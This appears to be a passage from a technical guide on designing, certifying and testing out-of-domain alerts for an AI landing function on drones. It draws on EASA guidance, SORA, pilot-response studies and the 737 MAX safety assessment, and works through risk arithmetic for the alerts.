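Drones usually have a separate procedure for a lost link, and the designer has to check that this procedure is safe outside the AI function's domain. Returning to the launch site would take the multicopter up and out of the fog. Continuing the mission would be dangerous, because the drone would land at a spot the network had chosen from foggy images. Even a safe procedure may start too late if the drone first waits several seconds to see whether the link recovers, so in fog the out-of-domain stop should not wait for the lost-link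 timer.

The station could also send the drone an automatic receipt as soon as it displays the alert. With delays of 0.5 seconds each way, the receipt should reach the drone about 1 second after it sends the alert. If no receipt has arrived after 1.5 seconds, the drone can stop without waiting any longer for a pilot who may never have received the alert. The receipt would confirm only that the station displayed the alert, so the designer still has to allow for a pilot who does not notice it.

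After the link fails, the pilot may be unable to tell what the drone is doing. In flight tests, Ljungren tried to measure the time from a lost link to the automatic return. The team could not observe the change directly from the ground station, so they relied on conversations between the remote operator and a safety pilot on site. The two results were 6.9 and 49.4 seconds, but in the second case the operator had been exchanging messages with another safety pilot, and the true time was uncertain. Many operations have no safety pilot on site, so the ground station should show what the drone is programmed to do next and mark it as a prediction.

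A delayed link can also make a command out of date. If a "hover" command takes 5 seconds to arrive, the drone may already be below the commitment height, where another action could be safer. Commands for urgent situations should expire, and the station should alert the pilot when one does.

### When the fallback is itself dangerous

Letting the aircraft act first and informing the pilot afterwards is worthwhile only if the fallback is less likely to cause harm than waiting for the pilot. In the fog example, suppose 16% of alerts are true, 21% of pilots respond too late, and the network chooses a dangerous spot in 5% of foggy descents. Without a fallback, the chance of a dangerous landing after an alert is 0.16 × 0.21 × 0.05, or about 1 in 600. A short hover in clear airspace is probably less likely than that to cause similar harm, but a flight home through other traffic may not be.

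The same manoeuvre can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another.

| Situation | Fallback | How it could cause harm | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another aircraft approaches at the drone's height | Hover | The drone stays in its path | Descend to a height where crewed aircraft do not normally fly |
| The drone has lost both satellite positioning and camera navigation | Hover | Wind carries it into an obstacle | Climb above nearby obstacles, if the air above is clear |
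| The landing site is in fog and the battery is low | Land immediately | The drone lands on someone the network has not detected | Divert earlier, while enough charge remains |
| A strong headwind blows on the route home | Return to the launch site | The battery runs out on the way | Land at a closer site checked in advance |
| The drone has fixed wings | Stop | It cannot hover | Circle at a safe height |

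The drones in Ljungren's project returned to the launch site when they lost the link or the battery ran low, and landed when the battery became critically low. If a nearby aircraft was broadcasting its position, they descended to at least 50 feet above the local obstacles. To make these fallbacks safe, the designers set boundaries around obstacles and other high-risk areas, and required drones to descend slowly enough near the ground to limit injuries but fast enough higher up to avoid other aircraft.

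Two fallbacks can also conflict. The fog monitor may trigger a hover at 36 metres while the traffic system commands the multicopter to descend. The landing network has no effect above 10 metres, so a descent to 16 metres would satisfy both if it takes the drone out of the other aircraft's path. But a simultaneous critical battery alert would force a landing, and the drone would need a spot that does not depend on the network.

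It seems better to require a safe fallback for each foreseeable situation than to require the aircraft always to act before the pilot does. If one action is safe whatever the cause, the drone should take it immediately. If the right action depends on something only the pilot can find out, the drone should do whatever gives the pilot more time. If nothing would, the operator should keep the drone out of that situation while it depends on the AI function.

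### Procedures and training

The procedure for the fog warning, which EASA's objective EXP-18 calls for, should put the urgent step first and leave the diagnosis until the drone has stopped:

1. Press "hover", or confirm that the drone has stopped automatically.
2. Check that it is holding its height and position.
3. Note how long it can hover before it must leave.
4. Look for the cause in the camera picture and the measured contrast.
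5. Wait, climb or divert.

Pilots should memorize the first step, because opening a checklist could use up the 3 seconds to spare. The station can display the remaining steps.

Training has to make the first step automatic, even when the pilot doubts the alert or is doing something else. After the 2019 traffic experiment, Williams recommended teaching pilots to manoeuvre as soon as a warning appears, even if they are talking to air traffic control. A pilot who gets a fog alert should likewise press "hover" before finishing a conversation or checking whether the picture looks grey. A useful simulator session would include both true and false alerts, since pilots will see more false ones in service.

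Training for out-of-domain alerts could follow the model of Ljungren's project, in which operators took classroom lessons with knowledge tests, then practised in a simulator and had to pass proficiency checks. The requirements covered response times for urgent warnings and the transfer of control between people. An out-of-domain course could add a late alert, a failed link and a fallback that the pilot must override.

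Experience in another role may not prepare someone well enough for the remote operator's role. Of the two remote operators in the flight tests, the one with many more drone flying hours reported a higher workload. That operator had supervised during the simulator tests and so had less practice in the operator's role. The other had military drone experience and far more video game experience, so it is unclear what caused the difference in workload. The result still supports training people in the exact task they will perform.

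Procedures will not cover every case. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure existed for the malfunction. Pilots therefore need to understand what each AI function does and which other functions depend on it, so they can work out a response to an alert they have never practised.

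### One pilot supervising several aircraft

A pilot with several drones may need to handle several alerts within the same few seconds. Ljungren's team listed every task, its duration and how often the operator had to repeat it, then calculated how many drones one operator could supervise. The limit was six for the security patrols and level of automation they studied. The team assumed that no more than two drones would have to avoid other aircraft at the same time, because the drones flew at separate sites away from airports.

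Some of the flight tests took place at an airport, where three alerts overlapped. Across ten traffic alerts, the average time to start the avoidance manoeuvre was 3.9 seconds, well under the 9 seconds in the model. But the response to the third simultaneous alert took 24.7 seconds. Without it, the average would have been about 1.6 seconds, although some of these responses appear to have been automatic. One of the other overlapping alerts was unnecessary, triggered by a threshold that was too cautious, and it helped to delay the response to another drone.

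The median score on NASA's workload questionnaire was 23 out of 100, and the highest, 87, came from the flight with three simultaneous alerts. A supervisor was available to help, but when workload was low, supervisors became complacent and reacted more slowly to unusual events.

Fog makes it less reliable to assume that events are independent. Suppose six drones descend at about the same time, and each has a 1% chance of meeting fog. If the chances are independent, three or more drones will meet fog in about 2 of every 100,000 rounds of landings. If fog always covers either all six sites or none, all six drones will meet it in 1 of every 100 rounds. Sites far enough apart to prevent collisions may still have the same weather.

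Suppose two drones enter fog together and the pilot notices both alerts after 2 seconds. Deciding and commanding take 7 seconds per drone, so the pilot sends the first command after 9 seconds and the second after 16. Detection, link delay and the aircraft's response add another 3 seconds, so the second drone takes 19 seconds and stops too late. A single command to all the drones can solve this, and Ljungren's station let the operator hold, land or return them all at once. In fog, "hold all" would be the right choice and "land all" the worst.

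The pilot's work continues after the drones have stopped. In Ljungren's model, a drone avoiding traffic descends, waits and climbs back over about two and a half minutes, and the operator checks it for 2 seconds in every 10. Each affected drone therefore takes a fifth of the operator's attention. If drones hovering in fog need the same checks, five of them would take all of the pilot's attention, leaving no time to choose where any of them should go.

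*Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response To Understand Situational Awareness* describes an experiment that timed how quickly pilots looked at the right place when asked where a drone was, as the number of drones increased. A similar test with alerts would measure how long pilots take to notice an alert, separately from how long they take to decide what to do.

The operator can also prevent simultaneous alerts by staggering the landings, so that only one drone at a time is below 60 metres. Six descents of 30 seconds would then take 3 minutes instead of half a minute. If the first drone meets fog, the others can stay above it while the pilot decides what to do.

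## Testing the alert in proportion to the function's criticality

The more harm that could follow if an out-of-domain alert goes wrong, the more testing the alert needs. A design review may be enough for an AI function that only frames photographs. If the function decides where a drone lands, the developer also has to find out how often pilots miss the alert or respond too late.

### Classifying what can go wrong

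Engineers set a function's criticality by the worst credible effect of its failure. Airliner practice uses four classes of failure condition. A minor condition slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the crew's workload, and a major one does so significantly. A hazardous condition reduces margins by a large amount, or could seriously injure or kill a few people. A catastrophic one would typically destroy the aircraft and kill many people.

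A drone carries nobody, so its severity classes depend on the possible harm to people on the ground and in other aircraft. Suppose the multicopter is light and slow enough that landing on someone could cause serious injury but not death. The classes describe effects, so they also apply when the cause is fog and no part has failed.

| Event during the descent | Effect | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The network chooses a bad spot and the alert works | The pilot or an automatic stop ends the descent | Major, if the drone does stop in time |
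| The alert is missing but the chosen spot is good | The drone lands safely without its protection | Major |
| A false alert in clear air | A short hover and some extra work | Minor, unless hovering is itself dangerous |
| The alert is missing and the chosen spot is bad | The drone may land on someone | Hazardous; catastrophic if it could kill |

The class describes severity, so the developer has to work out the likelihood separately. In the figures used so far, 1% of descents meet fog, the monitor detects the fog in 95% of those descents, the network picks a dangerous spot in 5% of them, and 21% of pilots respond too late to an alert. The monitor therefore misses the fog and the network picks a dangerous spot in 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05 of descents, or 1 in 40,000. The monitor alerts correctly, but the pilot responds too late and the network picks a dangerous spot, in 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.21 × 0.05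 of descents, or about 1 in 10,000.

Late responses therefore cause about four times as many dangerous landings as missed alerts. Raising detection from 95% to 99% would cut total dangerous landings by only about 13%, while an automatic stop would prevent most of them.

The figure of 1 in 40,000 is also correct only if the monitor's misses and the network's errors are unrelated, and they may not be. For example, a bank of fog that covers half the picture could hide a wall but leave the average contrast above the limit. If the network chose a dangerous spot in 40% of the descents that the monitor missed, both would fail in 1 descent in 5,000.

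### Assurance levels and independence

The failure condition's class determines the development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously the developer must specify, build and check a function. For airliners, a catastrophic condition normally leads to level A, a hazardous one to B, a major one to C and a minor one to D. Engineers assign a level to the function and to each item of software or hardware that performs it. An item's level can differ from the function's, as EASA confirmed in its response to comments on its safety assessment guidance for drones.

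On this basis the landing function needs level B, because a bad landing spot without an alert is hazardous. This is a problem for the developer because EASA says in Issue 02 that, until it has more experience with the technology, it will accept only AI/ML constituents that contain no items at level A or B.

Developers usually lower an item's assurance level through independence. If harm requires two unrelated failures, the developer can put the most rigorous work into preventing one of them. For example, a conventional monitor with an automatic stop could meet level B, and the network level C. But EASA also rules out reducing the assurance level of items within an AI/ML constituent, so the monitor and the stop probably have to sit outside it. Issue 02 complicates this because it lists ODD monitoring among the requirements for the constituent itself. A developer planning to rely on an outside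 monitor should agree the arrangement with EASA before building it.

The monitor is not independent of the model if both use the same camera or the same written ODD, even if they run on separate computers. If the team left snow out of the ODD because it forgot that snow hides obstacles, the model will have no snow in its training data and the monitor will have no limit for snow. Giving the monitor a laser scanner that detects fog droplets would make it independent of the camera, but would not fix an omission in the ODD. The developer should list everything the monitor and the model share and test what happens when each shared part fails.

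### The 737 MAX and assumptions about pilots

The "major" rating in the table above for a bad spot with a working alert rests on the assumption that something stops the drone in time. Boeing relied on a similar assumption for the 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The aircraft had a software function called MCAS, which moved the tail stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor measured a high angle between the wing and the airflow. On both flights a sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

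Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as major. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing based this classification on assumptions, allowed by FAA guidance, that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it at once with the normal controls, and follow the runaway stabiliser procedure if it continued.

Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, but the tests reproduced only the stabiliser's movement, not the sensor fault that caused it. On the real flights, the same fault also shook the captain's control column, which is a stall warning, and triggered messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB compared the two flights that crashed and an earlier Lion Air flight that landed safely. Each crew responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB stressed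 that it was not analysing the accident pilots' actions, so its criticism is of Boeing's assessment.

A drone developer could easily repeat the mistake by showing "HOVER. LANDING SPOT SUSPECT" on a display with no other alerts and timing the pilot's response. Real fog could set off several alerts at once, so a better test adds fog to the simulated camera images and lets every system on the drone react.

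The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Manufacturers that assume pilots will respond immediately and correctly to a failure should consider every alert that could accompany it, and should change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond that way. The FAA should develop methods for checking such assumptions, and standards for tools that show pilots which action to take first.

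Some changes came before the report. In November 2018, after the first crash, the FAA ordered a fuller description of the runaway stabiliser procedure in the flight manual. After the second crash four months later, Boeing changed the software. Air101 (2019) reported the FAA's account of the plan, in which MCAS would use both sensors, would not operate if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and could operate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020.

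The software changes make the outcome depend less on how quickly a pilot diagnoses the fault. An automatic stop does the same for the multicopter.

### How EASA scales its objectives

Issue 02 adjusts its objectives according to two criteria, the assurance level and the AI level. EASA treats them as largely independent, so a Level 1A system that only displays information can still be safety-critical. The assurance table matches the aircraft scale to two air traffic management scales, AL and SWAL.

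| Aircraft (DAL) | AL | SWAL | Accepted at first in an AI/ML constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | No |
| B | 2 | – | No |
| C | 3 | 2 | On the aircraft scale only |
| – | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| D | 5 | 4 | Yes |

Depending on the assurance level, the developer should satisfy an objective with independence, should satisfy it without the independence requirement, or may choose whether to satisfy it. "With independence" normally means that someone other than the item's developer checks the work. It does not refer to the monitor's independence from the network.

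Each objective applies to AI Levels 1A to 2B, 1B to 2B, 2A and 2B, or 2B alone. Because every group includes 2B, if the landing function is Level 2B, all the monitoring objectives (EXP-04 to EXP-08), alert objectives (EXP-18 and EXP-19) and human factors objectives (HF-01 to HF-34) apply, except those for features it lacks, such as spoken dialogue. Only a low assurance level can make any of them optional. If the function is Level 2A, the objectives for 2B alone do not apply either.

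A developer may still need to meet an objective that is optional. If the safety assessment relies on the pilot to stop the descent, omitting the timely information that EXP-19 calls for would undermine the assessment, whatever strength the table gives the objective.

### SORA and the human factors evaluation

SORA, the risk assessment for most "specific" category operations, requires more evidence for riskier operations. The current European version is SORA 2.5, in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). The operator combines the risk to people on the ground with the risk of a mid-air collision to find a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) from I to VI. The SAIL determines how robustly the operation must meet each of 17 operational safety objectives (OSOs). An operator could use the same landing function at SAIL II over farmland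 and at SAIL IV over a town.

OSO #20 calls for a human factors evaluation showing that the interface suits the operation.

| Robustness | What the interface has to achieve | Evidence | Design approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (SAIL II and III) | Clear, succinct information and controls that do not confuse the crew, tire them unreasonably or contribute to errors | Inspection or analysis | Statement of compliance from the designer |
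| Medium (SAIL IV and V) | Same as low | Demonstrations or simulations, with reasons why the simulation is valid | SAIL IV: EASA design verification report; SAIL V: full or restricted type certificate |
| High (SAIL VI) | Also acceptable workload in normal and emergency situations, effective emergency procedures with known delays, and suitable priorities for alarms | Same as medium | Full or restricted type certificate |

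For SAIL III, the designer declares compliance on forms that accompany EASA's *Means of compliance (MoC) for the design of UAS*. A fog alert could therefore enter service at SAIL III before any pilot has responded to it, even in a simulator. The appraisals of workload, delay and alarm priority become explicit only at SAIL VI. That threshold seems too high for this alert because, at any SAIL, a delay of a few seconds decides whether it works. A developer would do well to appraise all three at every SAIL.

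The British version, the CAA's *OSO 20*, has the same steps but makes the applicant responsible for the evaluation. At low robustness the CAA may still assess the detailed evidence, and at high robustness it may ask to watch the evaluation. The CAA's guidance warns that several alarms in an emergency can distract the pilot from the right response, and it allows designs or procedures that give less prominence to the less important alarms.

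Both authorities also accept test flying as an alternative at low robustness. EASA requires at least 30 failure-free hours for SAIL I, 300 for SAIL II and 3,000 for SAIL III. It does not consider the method feasible from SAIL IV upwards, but the CAA also allows it at SAIL IV.

These hours may reveal little about an out-of-domain alert. If each flight lasts half an hour and 1% of descents meet fog, 3,000 hours would include 6,000 descents, about 60 of them in fog. An operator who doesn't fly when fog is likely may meet none. If the alert failed but the aircraft landed safely by luck, the failure might also go unrecorded. EASA requires test points at the operational limits, but a developer who wants evidence about the alert has to plan flights or simulations that cross the limits of the ODD.

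### A test programme in order

CS 25.1302, the airliner specification for crew equipment, and its guidance offer a framework for the rest. The FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013), the American counterpart of that guidance, covers controls, displays and system behaviour and describes a method for planning the work. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* contains the European guidance, under which findings may vary with a system's novelty, complexity and degree of integration. An out-of-domain alert is new and depends on several other systems, so similarity to an existing alert is weak evidence for it.

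*Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation*, from the aircraft industry association GAMA, follows the guidance and separates evaluations from tests. Evaluations can start with sketches, when changes are still cheap, while tests come near the end of a programme, for certification credit.

The developer should set the pass criteria before seeing any results. Otherwise, the developer may be tempted to exclude the slowest pilot's result by deciding that the pilot was tired. The criteria below are invented examples for the multicopter without an automatic stop.

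| Stage | Measures | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Task analysis | Time and information needed for each step | A pilot slower than 95% of others still stops the drone within 15 seconds of entering fog |
| Review against guidance | Departures from the guidance | A documented reason for each |
| Part-task trials | Detection, understanding of the message, wrong button presses | All 60 participants choose "hover" for the right drone |
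| Simulation | Detection, time to the correct command, wrong actions, workload | All 60 pilots send "hover" within 12 seconds; no workload score above 70 out of 100 |
| Flight test | Height of the alert, link delay, time to stop | Detection, link and aircraft take no more than 3 seconds together on any run |
| In-service monitoring | Alert rate, share of true alerts, response times, missed departures | Each stays within a limit set before service |

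**Task analysis** breaks the pilot's response into steps and records what the pilot must know and do at each one. It produces the time budget and a list of plausible errors, such as hovering the wrong drone or acknowledging the alert without acting. Issue 02 asks developers to identify the users, their expected expertise and the tasks they share with the AI system, so developers should already have much of the material.

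**The review** compares the design with the guidance line by line. EASA provides example compliance matrices for CS 25.1302, which list each requirement alongside how the applicant will show compliance. The DOT's *Demonstrating Compliance for Alerts* (2013) quotes FAA guidance that applicants should document any divergence and explain their decisions about novel features. A review can find letters that are too small or a caution in the wrong colour, but it cannot measure whether pilots will still believe an alert after several false ones.

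**Part-task trials** test one piece of the response at a time. Participants might hear the tone against 60 decibels of office noise, or read the message and press a button. The trials are short, so the developer can run them with many people and several versions of the wording. A ten-minute trial could have shown that many pilots did not recognise the traffic symbols described earlier, before anyone built a full simulation.

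### Simulation with representative pilots

The simulation has to show whether pilots still respond correctly to the alert while performing the whole task. GAMA notes that current guidance lacks detailed criteria for choosing representative pilots. The developer's own test pilots are a poor choice because they know what the alert means and expect it. The sample should match the pilots who will do the job in terms of training, experience, hearing and colour vision, and some should be tested at the end of a long shift.

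Tests should measure how pilots recover from errors as well as the errors themselves. CATA, a group of authorities that certify large airliners, points out that even well-trained crews make errors. If a pilot presses "hover" for drone two by mistake, notices, and then stops drone three within the time limit, the analyst should record both the error and the recovery.

*Surprise* is the hardest condition to reproduce. The pilots can carry out an ordinary delivery task without being told that the session concerns alerts, and receive one true fog alert near the end. Later alerts will no longer surprise them, so only the first can measure their response to a surprise.

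Giving pilots a history of false alerts takes more time. If false alerts occur in 5% of clear descents, a pilot needs about 100 clear descents to experience five. At 30 seconds each, these take 50 minutes, which fits into one session. A comparison group without false alerts would show how much the history slows pilots down, but that comparison belongs in an earlier evaluation. Every pilot in the final test should have the history, because pilots in service will have experienced false alerts.

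*Night* can be relevant even to a network approved only for daylight, because the station can be in another time zone. A tired pilot may be sitting in a dark, quiet room while the drone lands in sunshine. The test should check that the pilot can read the red message without being dazzled and stays alert enough to respond.

When a test presents multiple alerts, they should have realistic causes, such as fog that affects several functions while other drones report low batteries. CS 25.1302 supports testing such combinations. The US version, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 25.1302*, requires that trained crews be able to do their tasks safely with the equipment "individually and in combination with other such systems".

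The multicopter would fail this stage without an automatic stop. If 21% of pilots take longer than 12 seconds, about 13 of the 60 would be late. The developer would not need to test all 60, because a group of ten would include at least one late response about 90% of the time. A small trial is often enough to reveal a bad design, but passing one is only weak evidence that the design is good.

If the drone stops automatically, the pilot no longer has to send "hover" within 12 seconds. The test criteria are instead that the pilot must not cancel the stop by mistake and must choose whether to wait, climb or divert before the drone uses up its 60 seconds of hovering time.

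### Flight test and service

Flight tests check the assumptions built into the simulation. FAA guidance in the DOT collection calls for production-quality hardware in tests meant to show compliance. A development laptop, for example, may display the alert faster than the tablet customers receive.

The team cannot schedule fog, but it can simulate it by fitting a diffusing filter over the lens. A filter may trigger the monitor differently from real fog, so flights in real fog are still necessary to measure the detection rate. The team can make these flights over an empty field, with mannequins and a safety pilot, and with the descent programmed to stop well above the ground. On other flights, the team should cut the C2 link just before the alert, delay a command, and make the automatic stop conflict with another fallback.

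A few pilots should also receive the alert unexpectedly during real flights. They will be too few to establish a miss rate, but their response times help show whether the simulation is valid. If the pilots take 2 seconds longer to respond than in the simulator, the developer has to explain the difference or add it to the time budget.

Two objectives in Issue 02 apply after approval. Under SA-02, the developer identifies the data to record for continuous safety assessment, and under SA-03 sets target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that the design assumptions still hold. The fog monitor should give about 59 alerts in 1,000 descents. Chance alone would rarely produce more than 81, so a higher count would justify an investigation. The cause could be new roofs, a worn lens or more fog than expected. Pilots would also be experiencing a different history of alerts from the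 pilots in the simulator.

Missed alerts are harder to find because nobody reports them. Only about 5 of 9,410 silent descents took place in fog. An analyst who reviewed the recorded images from 200 randomly chosen silent descents would have about a 10% chance of finding even one that took place in fog. Reviewing silent descents made when a nearby weather station reported poor visibility is more productive.

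### What a clean result proves

Suppose all 60 pilots respond correctly in the simulator. If the true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Independent trials, no misses | Miss rate still possible | Chance that a design with a true miss rate of 1% passes |
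|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 82% |
| 60 | 5% | 55% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost none |

EASA's 30, 300 and 3,000 flight hours follow the same rule, with hours in place of trials.

Sixty trials without a miss therefore show only that pilots probably miss the alert less than about one time in 20. Even a good design, with a true miss rate of 1%, would fail this criterion nearly half the time. The developer could allow one miss, but would have to plan for 93 trials from the start to support the same 5% limit. Adding trials only after a miss would weaken the result.

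Testing three pilots with 20 alerts each may cost less than testing 60 pilots with one alert each, but the 60 trials are not independent, because a pilot who does not hear high tones or misunderstands the message may miss every alert. In an extreme case, 5% of pilots always miss the alert and the rest never do. A test with 60 pilots would then have a 95% chance of including at least one who misses it. With only three pilots, the developer would see 60 successes 86% of the time.

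A common correction reduces the number of trials to

effective trials = *N* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

where *N* is the total, *k* the number per pilot and *ρ* the correlation between trials by the same pilot. With six pilots, ten trials each and a correlation of 0.3, the 60 trials are worth about 16. A clean result then leaves a miss rate of up to 17%.

The correction does not account for learning. Repeated encounters, as in the NASA warning study, are useful for comparing displays, but a pilot who keeps seeing the alert comes to expect it. Each pilot can therefore supply only one trial of an unexpected alert, so establishing a 1% limit would take about 300 pilots. Even then, the results would cover only the fog scenario in the test. Responses during a quiet descent are little evidence of how pilots would respond when three other drones need attention.

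### How much credit the pilot can have

A safety assessment gives credit for pilot action when it counts the pilot's response as a reason a failure will not cause harm. After 60 independent successes, a cautious developer would assume that one pilot in 20 still fails. The 95% detection rate needs its own evidence, from tests of the monitor in fog.

With both figures, missed alerts and late pilots each contribute about 1 dangerous landing in 40,000 descents, or 1 in 20,000 together. Without any alert, the figure would be 1 in 2,000, so the alert and the pilot reduce the risk about tenfold. At one descent per half-hour flight, the multicopter would have a dangerous landing about once in 10,000 flight hours. On an airliner, a hazardous condition should occur no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. The drone may not have to meet the airliner figure, but no feasible number of pilot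 trials could close a gap that large.

The missing evidence is also hard to obtain through analysis. A joint FAA and industry study from 2002, cited by the NTSB, found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. By 2019 the NTSB thought more rigorous methods probably existed, but they were not yet common or required in certification.

Credit also depends on the conditions of the test. If 60 pilots each watched one drone, the result does not cover a pilot who supervises five, and the operating limits should reflect that. If the drone stops itself, the assessment needs little credit for the pilot's speed and depends instead on the automatic stop. Engineers can trigger that stop thousands of times in simulation without the repetition affecting the result, as it would with pilots who came to expect the fog.
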